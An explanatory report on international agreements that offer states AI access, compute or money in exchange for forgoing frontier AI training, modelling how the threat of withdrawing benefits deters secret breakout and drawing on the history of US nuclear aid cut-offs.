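# Conditional Benefits in AI Agreements: How Far Withdrawal Can Deter Breakout

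## What a conditional AI bargain is and who has proposed one

A conditional AI bargain is an arrangement between states in which one side supplies access to advanced AI, computing power or money for as long as the other side refrains from building the most advanced AI itself and lets outsiders check. As of December 2026, no treaty of this kind is in force. Researchers have been outlining versions since 2023, mostly because they worry that a very capable system could help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developers' control, and that states racing to build such systems will cut corners on safety. The bargain compensates states that are behind for staying behind, which a ban alone would not do.

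### An invented case

Suppose the national AI laboratory of Maravia, a rich, mid-sized country, plans to train a *frontier model*, one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Training takes *compute*, the processing power of large numbers of specialised chips. A coalition led by the United States offers Maravia a deal. Maravia would cancel the training run and any later run above an agreed size, and admit inspectors to its data centres. In return, its hospitals, ministries and universities could use the coalition's best model over the internet, and its scientists would get a block of compute for permitted work. The access would continue for as long as the inspectors found nothing wrong.

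The coalition is the *provider* and Maravia is the *recipient*. Maravia's *restraint* is its promise, together with the checks that back it. *Breakout* occurs if Maravia starts a forbidden run, openly or in a hidden data centre. *Conditionality* means making a benefit depend on conduct. The provider can respond to breakout with *revocation*, which ends access and sets no route back, or with *suspension*, which stops access until Maravia meets stated conditions. The strength of the threat depends on the provider's *leverage*, which is what Maravia would lose from a cut-off after accounting for whatever it could use instead. Maravia wants *assurance*, a reason to believe that access will continue if it complies.

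Most drafters define the agreed size by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, used to train a model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread. Models above the threshold usually face oversight, and a few drafts add a higher ceiling above which nobody may train at all. Drafters favor compute because chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, so inspectors can count them. But compute is only a rough measure of danger, and better algorithms let a laboratory reach the same capability with less of it. Several drafts therefore provide for regular revision of the threshold, in one case at a yearly meeting in Geneva. The limit is likely to fall after a recipient signs, so the recipient is promising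 more restraint than the initial limit requires.

### Three uses of a benefit

Providers hand over benefits for different reasons, and only one of those reasons involves a threat.

Benefits can persuade Maravia to sign an agreement by making membership better than staying outside. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) found such incentives to join in two of the security agreements they studied: members of the chemical weapons treaty get support for peaceful chemistry, and members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) get support for peaceful nuclear energy. But a benefit already delivered in full, such as a cash payment on signing, gives Maravia no reason to comply afterwards.

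A benefit can keep a signatory compliant only if it is still to come and the provider can stop it. The chemical weapons treaty offers a discouraging example. Wasil and colleagues recount that Syria lost certain rights and privileges under the treaty because it used chemical weapons and failed to cooperate with inspections. Whatever Syria stood to lose had not been enough to prevent the attacks.

Donors may also offer help for its own sake. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends controlled cross-border flows of compute, algorithms and data so that developing countries can catch up, and cites the technology-transfer provisions of world trade law as a model. A donor with that aim has little reason to threaten a cut-off, since it would hurt the people the donor set out to help.

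One subsidised model subscription can serve all three purposes at once, so the parties may misunderstand each other about what it is for. Maravia's health ministry may regard it as aid while security officials on the provider's side regard it as leverage, and neither discovers the misunderstanding until someone uses that leverage.

### Withheld reward or penalty?

If Maravia's yearly income would be 100 without a deal and 130 with one, a cut-off in the first year returns it to 100, and its government can fairly call that a withheld reward. Five years later, the hospitals have scrapped their old software and the engineers from the national laboratory have emigrated. A cut-off now leaves income at 85, lower than if Maravia had never signed, so the same act looks like a penalty. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that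 if leading states suddenly withdraw benefits a recipient had planned on, they can leave it more vulnerable and dependent than it was before.

The two baselines apply to different decisions. A government deciding whether to sign compares 130 with 100, while one deciding whether to cheat compares 130 with 85 plus whatever the forbidden model would bring. Growing dependence therefore strengthens the provider's threat against cheating, but it also gives a government that foresees the fall to 85 a reason not to sign.

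The baseline also depends on what Maravia can buy on the market. If it could buy subscriptions to the same model, its income without the deal might be 125, and the bargain would add only 5. The provider would then have little reward to withhold. Its only large threat would be to shut Maravia out of an ordinary market, which would clearly be a penalty. The real situation for commercial models is close to this. Dennis and colleagues note that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries in January 2025. Model access can work as a reward only if the provider has something better than the commercial product, or has first closed the market.

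The United States came close to making a conditional AI bargain with a rule due to take effect in May 2025. The rule covered the sale of the most powerful AI chips, and the storage of advanced model weights (the trained parameters of a model), in every country. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it, close allies faced almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries could not buy, and a large middle category fell between them. The Trump administration signalled that it would repeal the rule before it took effect. If the rule had stood, American officials could have presented chip access as a privilege for well-behaved partners, but a middle-category country that had bought chips freely the year before would have had good reason to see the rule as a restriction on access it already had.

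### The nuclear model

Most authors take the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, as their precedent. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In exchange, Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of civilian equipment, materials and know-how. The nuclear powers also promise to negotiate towards disarmament, though many other members think they have not kept this promise. Only states that keep their promise about weapons have the right to civilian technology, so the exchange is conditional in principle, but the treaty contains no procedure for stopping the assistance. The IAEA, which runs its own assistance programme, reports violations to the United Nations Security Council, which decides on any sanctions.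 Five decades of practice have filled this gap unevenly, and the AI proposals have the same gap.

### The proposals

Dennis and colleagues survey the field but do not draft a treaty. They find three motives behind calls to share AI's benefits: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination (a country's ability to develop and regulate technology on its own terms), and the geopolitical interests of the states that lead in AI. Conditional bargains fall under the geopolitical motive. Access could depend on joining a safety agreement, and credible promises of a share in the proceeds could persuade a lagging state that it gains more by leaving the race than by staying in it. But they warn that some models of AI competition imply the opposite effect, because sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and laggard and so tempts the laggard into a race it would otherwise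 have sat out. When discussing self-determination, they treat withdrawal as a risk to recipients that calls for "commitment and accountability mechanisms". Clare, Manning and Dennis summarize the report in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, where they note that a leading state may see the dependence that worries a recipient as an advantage.

The proposal closest to the Maravia case is O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), which borrows from Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. O'Keefe suggests that the United States and its allies form a club whose members commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing the benefits of safe systems, and coordinating, chiefly through export controls, so that outsiders cannot undercut them. The benefits could include subsidised model access, reserved computing capacity, help with adapting models to local needs, and cash.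 O'Keefe describes them as compensation for the burdens of regulation, which presents them as a reason to join. He raises the threat of withdrawal later, in a single sentence, writing that noncompliant states "would risk being expelled" and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

O'Keefe also sees that a badly designed benefit can help a state break out. A recipient that holds chips and model weights on its own soil could leave the agreement and keep them, so he wants sharing that is robust to defection. He does not supply a procedure for expulsion, which leaves open who would vote, on what evidence, for which breaches, and whether an expelled state could return. Expulsion would also depend on detecting a breach, and he concedes that nobody yet knows whether states can monitor and verify such an agreement at acceptable cost.

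*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) relies on trade much more than on aid. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, checking that each state has adopted common safety rules and can enforce them on its companies. Participating states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export specialised chips to them. Civil aviation already works in a similar way. A United Nations agency audits each state's oversight of its airlines, and American regulators can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if they find that the country falls short of the agency's standards.

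The proposal includes an optional rule that a state must write these trade restrictions into its own law to earn a certificate. Punishing a violator normally takes political will, and each government would rather leave the job to another. If the restrictions are already law, they apply by default, and a government would have to act to spare a violator. Trager and colleagues accept that such a strict agreement would be harder to launch and could unravel if a few large markets left. In the previous section's terms, the restrictions are a penalty because they take away trade that states already have. The report includes an appendix on whether they comply with international trade law.

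The scheme is least developed on revocation. The chapter on its design explains how a state earns a certificate and what consequences it faces without one, but gives no procedure for withdrawing a certificate. This omission matters more here than in O'Keefe's essay because, if the trade restrictions follow automatically, the decision to withdraw the certificate is the only point at which anyone exercises judgement.

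A more recent proposal from Oxford, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 1 December 2025), combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety". This could mean access that stops when a recipient breaks a safety rule, or access to things that are safe to hand over. A companion post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), fits the second reading better. It recommends development help, including shared public AI infrastructure and patent pools, and none of its recommendations has terms for withdrawal.

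Two other designs offer different forms of access. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving participating states either use of a model hosted centrally by a US-led partnership or a copy held by a licensed local entity, which inspectors would have to monitor for unauthorised copying. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have Washington and Beijing lead a group of states that caps the size of training runs but keeps today's safe applications available.

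### Who could sign one

The United States is the obvious provider. It hosts most of the leading developers, and by O'Keefe's 2024 count, it and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the AI chip supply chain. But Washington could not run a chip embargo alone, because the chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands and most of the advanced chips come from Taiwan. China, the other leading AI state, could be a rival provider. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, observe that poorer countries already feel pressure to choose between the two as suppliers. A recipient with a second supplier would lose less if the first cut it off.

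The recipients that matter most are states with the money or talent to approach the frontier. Dennis and colleagues named France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as places where companies were trying to do so in early 2025. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, has already given the US government advice that resembles the bargain. It recommended supporting access to useful AI applications, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier compute, and continuing to build data centres with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia under safeguards that preserve the American lead. Governments do join American-led groupings on AI, and Israel and Qatar joined the same one within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026).

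Most states could not train a frontier model, with or without an agreement. Their membership may still be worth having, because a rival could otherwise build data centres on their territory or route chips through their ports. But they have no frontier programme that a threat to withdraw benefits could deter, so for them the bargain is mostly aid that comes with inspections.

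## How the threat of losing benefits deters breakout

A state that could build a frontier model will keep to the agreement if it values honest membership more than a secret attempt to cheat. A few lines of algebra are enough to compare the two.

### The calculation

Suppose Maravia receives benefits worth b at the start of every year. Its government values a benefit next year less than the same benefit now, so each year of delay multiplies the value by a *discount factor* d, a number between 0 and 1. If d is 0.9, a benefit of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it arrives next year and 0.81 if it arrives in two years. Permanent compliance is worth b + db + d²b + ..., which equals b/(1 − d). With b = 1 and d = 0.9, the total is 10, the same as ten years' benefits delivered today.

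Now suppose Maravia starts a secret training project that takes T years. In each year inspectors discover it with probability p, and discovery ends both the benefits and the project. Maravia collects the first year's benefits for certain. It collects the second year's only if the first year passes without discovery, so they are worth d(1 − p)b today. Writing x for d(1 − p), the benefits it can expect to collect while cheating are worth b(1 − x^T)/(1 − x). If the project goes undiscovered for all T years, Maravia then has a forbidden model worth W, and the prospect of that is worth x^T W today. Breakout as a whole is worth

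b(1 − x^T)/(1 − x) + x^T W

and the threat deters Maravia if this comes to less than b/(1 − d).

If T = 4 and p = 0.2, then x = 0.72. The benefits collected while cheating are worth about 2.61, and each unit of W is worth about 0.27, so breakout beats the 10 from compliance only if W is above about 27.5. Maravia would therefore pass up a model worth nearly three times everything the provider would ever give it, because the model would take four years to get and Maravia has only a 41 percent chance of going undiscovered that long. At p = 0.5 that chance falls to 6 percent, and the threat deters breakout until W reaches about 201.

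| Change from the basic case (b = 1, d = 0.9, T = 4, p = 0.2) | Largest W that the threat deters |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| No inspections (p = 0) | 10 |
| p = 0.1 | 16.3 |
| p = 0.5 | 201 |
| Benefits doubled (b = 2) | 55 |
| Project takes 1 year | 12.5 |
| Project takes 2 years | 16 |
| Project takes 6 years | 50 |
| Less patient government (d = 0.7) | 13.1 |

Doubling the benefits doubles the threshold, while raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies it by seven, because the chance of going undetected shrinks with every year the project runs. Inspections therefore add little against a short project. If Maravia needs only one year, a detection rate of 0.2 raises the threshold from 10 to 12.5.

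These figures also assume that each year's inspections are a fresh chance to find the project, which may not be true. Suppose one hidden site in five is easy to find and inspectors find it in the first year, but they never find the other four. The first-year detection rate is still 0.2, but the threshold drops from 27.5 to 13.4.

### What the provider can change

The provider has the most control over b, which is the income a member would lose each year if cut off, not the cost of supplying the benefits. In the earlier example, Maravia had an income of 130 as a member and 85 after a cut-off in the fifth year, so b is 45. In the basic case, the threat of losing this amount deters Maravia from any project worth less than about 1,240, or twelve years of its income before the deal. If a rival supplier could replace 30 of the 45, b would fall to 15 and the threshold to about 410.

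The detection rate depends heavily on how large a hidden data centre has to be. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined the verification methods in eight proposed agreements. Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Paper trails help but have gaps. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Because better algorithms keep reducing that compute, the detection rate is likely to fall over the life of an agreement, and the same benefits will then deter less.

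The provider can lengthen T by keeping chips scarce. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, because so few companies make the chips and the machines that produce them. But some benefits shorten T. Offering chips and technical training might raise b by half but cut the length of a secret project from four years to two. The threshold would then fall to 24, even though Maravia would be getting more.

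The provider has little control over W and d. W includes any security, prestige or income the recipient expects from a forbidden model, and d reflects how far ahead its government looks. A government that expects to lose office soon has a low d, so it places less value on both a model that is four years away and the future benefits it would lose. In the basic case, the second effect is larger, so the threshold falls by half when d drops to 0.7.

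The calculation also assumes that the provider can do more than cut off benefits, since ending a model subscription does not switch off the chips in a hidden data centre. The threat is far weaker if the project can continue after it is discovered. Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to address this problem. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could hold kill switches for the other's new chips, or the two could put new data centres in third countries, where either could destroy them without starting a war.

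### Agreements Have a Clock

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, makes a similar calculation for a pause like the one in Plan A. Two rivals, a leader and a follower six months behind, both stop advancing their AI and pay for monitoring. Neither gives the other any benefits, and if one is caught breaking out, the other penalises it by restarting its programme. A rival that cheats therefore risks losing the truce, whereas Maravia would risk losing its subscription, but both face the same kind of choice.

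Findings arrive at random, at an average rate of m per month. If the compliant side has w months in which a response would still help, the chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw). This is the continuous version of yearly inspections that each catch a project with probability p, for which the chance of catching it within T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T. For breakout by the follower, Gan defines w as the time the follower would need to catch up with a leader that has stopped. In the example this takes 12 months, twice the follower's lag, because the follower makes most of its progress by absorbing the leader's ideas and has fewer left to absorb as it catches up.

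Each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, an open race at 1.0, a breakout that the rival does not answer at 3.2, and waiting while the rival advances at 0.6. Compared with mutual restraint, a country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it in time. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32 percent. If inspectors find secret programmes at a rate of m a month and have w months to catch a cheat, m must be at least (1/w) × ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)]. For a 12-month window, the minimum is 0.032 findings a month, a rate at which inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme.

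Monitoring must also cost little enough for both countries to accept it. It costs each country 27m, and restraint is worth 1.5 more than an open race, so neither will agree to an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. The value of 0.032 at the start of the pause is below this limit, so an agreement is possible. Each country then ends up with 1.64 after paying for monitoring, compared with 1.0 from racing.

At the deterrence threshold, however, a country that cheats succeeds about 68 percent of the time. Deterrence only requires cheating to be a bad bet, which it is even at two-to-one odds of success, because the cheat stands to lose 1.5 and gain 0.7. This is reassuring if governments calculate as Gan supposes, but much less so if one of them misjudges the odds or wants the forbidden model more than its rival thinks. Cutting the success rate to 10 percent would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three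 times what either country would pay for. At 0.056, the most either would pay for, about half of all breakouts would still succeed.

The clock in the title is the steady shrinking of the window w, the time a follower needs to catch up. Gan assumes that the world's computing power doubles every six months while AI capabilities stand still, so a secret programme that starts later can catch up faster. The follower's window falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year of pause and 5.7 after two. The monitoring needed for deterrence rises as the window shrinks, and it reaches the ceiling in month 18.9 of the pause, when the window is 6.9 months. Monitoring at half the price would keep the agreement viable until month 31.8, while at double the price the agreement could not start. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, so at the original price it could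 never be part of such an agreement.

The other country must also be willing to impose the penalty. Restarting the race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6, so it would restart. But those payoffs are based on fairly mild risks. When Gan uses the risks from the underlying scenario, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart. No amount of monitoring then deters the follower until about six months into the pause, when safety research has made a race less deadly. Cutting off benefits has an advantage here because the provider can do it without racing.

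Suppose the leader in the example gives the follower benefits worth 0.5, which stop if inspectors discover a breakout. The follower now has 2.0 to lose, and the detection chance needed to deter it falls from 32 to 26 percent. But if providing the benefits lowers the leader's payoff by 0.5, the leader gains less from the agreement and has more reason to cheat. Deterring the leader would then take more monitoring than it is willing to pay for, and the agreement fails on the first day. If providing them lowers the leader's payoff by only 0.1, the agreement works and lasts until nearly month 24. The provider therefore needs benefits that are valuable to the recipient but take little to supply. Access to an existing model may qualify, but cash does not.

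These dates are not forecasts. Gan says that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and strategic control, and the 68 percent figure follows directly from those values. The limit on monitoring applies more generally, because any agreement that states join voluntarily will have such a limit.

### Rewards and threats in international relations

Political scientists have studied similar bargains over weapons for decades. The closest match is *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), in which one state rewards another for not arming and stops the reward if it detects cheating. The benefit, b, can't exceed what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, because a provider that promised more would itself do better to break the deal. Monitoring has to be better when the recipient could arm more quickly or would gain more by arming.

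The monitoring does not have to be perfect, but Coe and Vaynman identify an obstacle to raising p, the probability of detection. Inspectors who can rule out a secret weapons programme may also learn where a country is vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s because Saddam Hussein's government expected the United States to use what inspectors saw to help overthrow it. Inspectors verifying an AI agreement would face the same suspicion in any data centre that also served the armed forces. The provider therefore cannot always choose better inspections over larger benefits, even when better inspections would deter breakout more effectively in the model.

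*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) explains what might keep the provider paying. If the provider stops, the recipient starts building, and both lose the money they had saved by avoiding a weapons programme. This does not work if building is so expensive that the recipient would not build anyway, because the provider then has no reason to pay. It also does not work if building would shift power so far that the provider would rather attack, because the threat of war then deters the recipient instead. As Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) points out, Spaniel's model leaves out secret programmes, so it is a better guide to whether payments will last than to whether inspectors will detect cheating.

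Bas and Coe find that nuclear deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, and that the late deals have to be more generous. The algebra above also implies that late deals must offer more. Benefits of 1 a year deter a recipient whose W is 27.5 when its project has four years to run, but the same recipient would need 2.2 a year with one year left. A state that foresees this may turn down an early offer and keep building until a better one comes. Maravia might likewise learn that it can get better terms once a training run is half finished.

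A conditional benefit combines a promise of reward with a threat to withdraw it. Baldwin observes in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* that a promise costs most when it succeeds, because the promiser has to pay, while a threat costs most when it fails, because the threatener has to carry it out. If the AI bargain works, the provider pays every year for as long as it wants the recipient to show restraint. Expelling a recipient saves the provider money, unless the provider loses trade or an ally as a result.

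One way to reduce the cost of incentives is to shift from rewards to penalties over time. Dieckmann and his colleagues at IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, modeled an institution with a limited budget (IIASA 2014). It got the most cooperation at the lowest cost by rewarding cooperators while they were few, then punishing defectors once cooperation was common. Each policy costs little when it applies to few parties. The result applies poorly to AI because the model assumes very large populations, while only a handful of states could approach the frontier. After the switch, a cooperating state would also lose its benefits because other states had joined.

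Evidence from real cases is more encouraging, though hard to interpret. *Positive Inducements in International Statecraft*, a review of case studies and other research, concludes that incentives work better than sanctions and that the two together work better than either alone. But governments choose which tool to use. If they offer rewards mainly to states already willing to deal, the success rate overstates how well rewards work. Baldwin suspects the opposite, that governments have more reason to promise rewards when they expect to fail, because they don't have to deliver the reward if the promise fails. Unless a provider knows which pattern dominates, it cannot use the success rate to measure the effect of the reward.

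### What the models assume about governments

All these calculations assume that the government weighs the odds correctly, but Maravia acts on the detection rate it believes in, which may be wrong. If inspectors have a 0.2 probability of finding its project each year and its leaders think the probability is 0.1, the threat stops working at 16 years of benefits instead of 27.5. A provider that keeps its detection methods secret to prevent evasion may encourage this mistake. Baldwin adds that threats put their targets under stress, which can improve or impair their reasoning, and that threats can also provoke resistance. He also cites evidence that the side applying pressure tends to overestimate its chances of success. If both sides are too confident, the provider will set b too low for a recipient that already underestimates p.

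The provider also needs to know W, which the recipient has reasons to hide. Benson and Wen (2011), in *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, divide states into a "normal" type that gains little from nuclear weapons and a "motivated" type that wants them badly. The stronger state cannot tell which type it faces or whether that state has armed. If it were sure the other state had not armed, it would offer nothing. If the other state were sure of a generous offer, it would avoid the expense of arming, and the stronger state would have nothing to buy. The stronger state therefore makes offers only when it has to guess. Their model covers a single deal rather than a yearly benefit, but the provider faces the same uncertainty. In the basic case, setting b at 1 deters a recipient whose W is 20 but not one whose W is 60. Deterring both takes a b of about 2.2, which is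 three times what the easier recipient needs and gives every recipient a reason to pretend its W is high.

Inspections help with part of this problem. In a later comparison, Benson and Wen (2012) find that peace and non-proliferation are more likely in most circumstances when outsiders can verify whether a state has armed. But inspectors cannot measure how much a state wants weapons it has not yet built.

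The assumption that one decision-maker receives the benefits, bears the loss and chooses whether to cheat may be the one that fits AI worst. Gan acknowledges leaving out how governments and their own AI laboratories interact. In Maravia, the hospitals and universities would enjoy most of the benefits, while the defence ministry and the national laboratory would run any secret project and gain most from its success. If those two can act alone and feel only a tenth of the loss, b is 0.1 for them, and the threat fails once the model is worth more to them than 2.7 years of the country's benefits. The provider could direct more benefits to the people who might cheat, for example by reserving compute for the laboratory's scientists. But the skills the scientists gained from using it would also help them finish a secret project sooner.

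## What aid cut-offs did to nuclear weapons programmes

Since the 1970s the United States has threatened to cut off aid, arms sales and reactor fuel to countries that try to build nuclear weapons. These cases are the closest real test of the calculation above, because governments had to weigh a forbidden weapon against benefits that a provider could withdraw.

### The American laws

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment plants produce the uranium, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, Congress passed a series of laws, most of them named after their Senate sponsors, that made American benefits depend on what a country did with enrichment and reprocessing technology.

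| Law | Trigger | What stops | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symington amendment (1976) | Supplying or receiving enrichment technology without international inspection of all the recipient's nuclear sites | Economic and military aid | The president, if a cut-off would seriously harm vital US interests and the country gives assurances that it will not build weapons |
| Glenn amendment (1977, widened in 1994) | Supplying or receiving reprocessing technology; exploding a nuclear device; since 1994, also receiving a bomb, its design or its components | Aid; after an explosion, also arms sales, government credit, bank loans to the government and many exports | The president for technology, designs and components; only Congress for an explosion or a finished bomb |
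| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (1978) | Refusing inspection of all nuclear sites | Reactor fuel and equipment | The president, unless Congress overrules him |
| Pressler amendment (1985), for Pakistan only | No yearly certificate from the president that Pakistan has no nuclear device | Aid and arms sales | Nobody, unless Congress changes the law |

Highsmith, who spent thirty years as a State Department lawyer and worked on the 1998 sanctions against India and Pakistan, discusses these laws in *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?* (2023). Once reliable information points to a violation, he writes, the president cannot simply ignore the law and must make a formal finding, so the president's discretion lies mainly in the waivers.

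The Pressler amendment also reversed the default, so that aid to Pakistan would end unless the president signed a statement each year. The automatic trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues propose would work in much the same way.

How much a cut-off hurts a country depends on what it was receiving. Highsmith points out that most American allies receive no economic or military aid, so ending aid would hardly affect them, but a ban on arms sales could damage their defences.

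### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, around the time the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country. Seoul arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. In 1975 and 1976 American officials held up a loan for South Korea's second power reactor and warned that they would review the whole relationship, including defence. Canada, which was also selling South Korea a reactor, threatened to stop the sale unless Seoul gave up the reprocessing plant. South Korea cancelled the French contract in early 1976. It lost very little, because it gave in before most of the threats took effect.

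In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that the threat to South Korea's reactor supplies was powerful because the country was counting on nuclear power to reduce its dependence on imported oil, whose price had jumped in 1973.

Taiwan was in a similar position. It imported more than 80 percent of its energy, and its reactors needed American fuel. When Washington demanded an end to its weapons-related work, Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss a reply. Most argued that Taiwan had to accept, because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan accepted the American terms and kept its fuel supply. Miller's account of the meeting is second-hand, taken from a 2011 master's thesis, but it is rare evidence of officials making the comparison assumed in the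 models.

Taiwan secretly resumed some of its nuclear weapons work in the 1980s. In 1988, a Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States, and Washington then made Taiwan shut down the research reactor that could have supplied its plutonium. Taiwan had still wanted a bomb after the earlier threat changed its decision, so the threat worked only while someone was monitoring the programme.

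Both countries began weapons work before they had much nuclear power to lose. Construction of the power reactors gave the United States leverage it had lacked when the programmes began.

### Pakistan

The United States stopped aid to Pakistan in 1977 over another French reprocessing plant, restored it in 1978 after France backed out, and stopped it again in April 1979 after discovering that Pakistan was building an enrichment plant. The aid was modest, at tens of millions of dollars a year, and Pakistan continued the work.

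Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed the president to waive the Symington amendment for six years, and the Reagan administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion over the same period. Pakistan now had far more aid to lose, but it had good reason to think the aid would continue. In 1984 Reagan asked Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, not to enrich uranium beyond 5 percent. Pakistan went well past that level, and the United States kept sending aid. Even after the Pressler amendment, Reagan and then George H. W. Bush signed the certificate every year until 1989.

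Bush refused to sign in October 1990, less than two years after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan. Pakistan lost nearly $600 million in aid for the following year, as well as F-16 fighters it had already begun paying for. It said it had frozen production of highly enriched uranium, but it kept what it had made. It tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after India did.

The 1990 cut-off came too late to deter anything. As the earlier calculation showed, the threat of a cut-off weakens as a project nears completion. Once the work is finished, a government as patient as the one in the basic case will give up the result only if it values that result less than ten years of benefits. The United States had therefore withheld its threat when it would have been strongest.

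Scholars disagree about what Pakistan's case shows about rewards. *Stopping the Bomb* (Miller, 2018) argues that inducements work less well than sanctions. In a 2019 collection of reviews of the book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, *Roundtable XI-9*), Coe, whose model of arms bargains with Vaynman appears above, objects that a reward and a sanction are mirror images, so each should work if it is credible and large enough. On his reading, inducements failed in Pakistan because its government expected to receive them whether or not it stopped its nuclear weapons programme. This fits the 1980s well, when Pakistan was getting large benefits that were not, in practice, conditional on nuclear restraint.

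### India and the fuel for Tarapur

India's 1974 nuclear device used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada then ended nuclear cooperation with India. The United States kept supplying fuel for two American-built power reactors at Tarapur under a separate thirty-year commitment made in 1963.

The 1978 act put that promise in doubt because India refused to let inspectors into all of its nuclear sites. Indian officials replied that the new law could not cancel an existing contract. They also argued that if the United States stopped supplying fuel, India would be free to reprocess the used fuel at Tarapur. American consent rights and international inspections had kept that fuel out of any weapons programme, so a cut-off could have removed some of the restraints already on India.

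In 1980 the American nuclear regulator refused to license two more shipments of fuel for India's Tarapur reactors. President Carter overrode it, the House of Representatives voted to block him, and the Senate allowed the shipments by two votes. The dispute continued until 1982, when the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. India never opened all its nuclear sites to inspectors. Most of the other reactors it was building used natural uranium, which needs no enrichment, so control over Tarapur's fuel gave Washington little influence over the rest of the programme. India built usable weapons and tested again in 1998.

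Those tests triggered the part of the Glenn amendment that no president can waive. But Highsmith recounts that Congress began authorising waivers within six months and broadened them after the September 2001 attacks. He adds that India and Pakistan lost foreign investment for much longer than the sanctions lasted. In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of countries that export nuclear technology, to exempt India from its rule requiring inspection of all sites. Other governments could conclude that the penalty for a successful test was painful but temporary.

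### Miller's study and the selection effect

The four cases are mixed and too few to establish a pattern. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) uses a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. It measures each country's economic and security dependence on the United States. From the late 1970s, when new laws made the threat of sanctions credible, countries that depended heavily on the United States were less likely to start weapons programmes. But the sanctions the United States imposed after that rarely stopped programmes already under way.

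In his later book, Miller counts only three successes in 22 cases of sanctions imposed on existing programmes, or about 14 percent. He attributes the contrast to a *selection effect*. Governments consider the likely penalty before they start, and those with a lot to lose never begin. The United States therefore imposes sanctions mostly on governments that expected them and went ahead anyway.

Suppose twenty governments want a bomb. Fifteen would lose more from a cut-off than the bomb is worth to them, so they never start building. The other five start, the United States cuts them off, and one gives up. Counting only imposed sanctions would show one success in five, even though the threat prevented fifteen programmes and the cut-offs ended another. Fuhrmann, another reviewer in the roundtable, compares such a count to judging speed limits by the number of tickets and ignoring the drivers who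 slow down.

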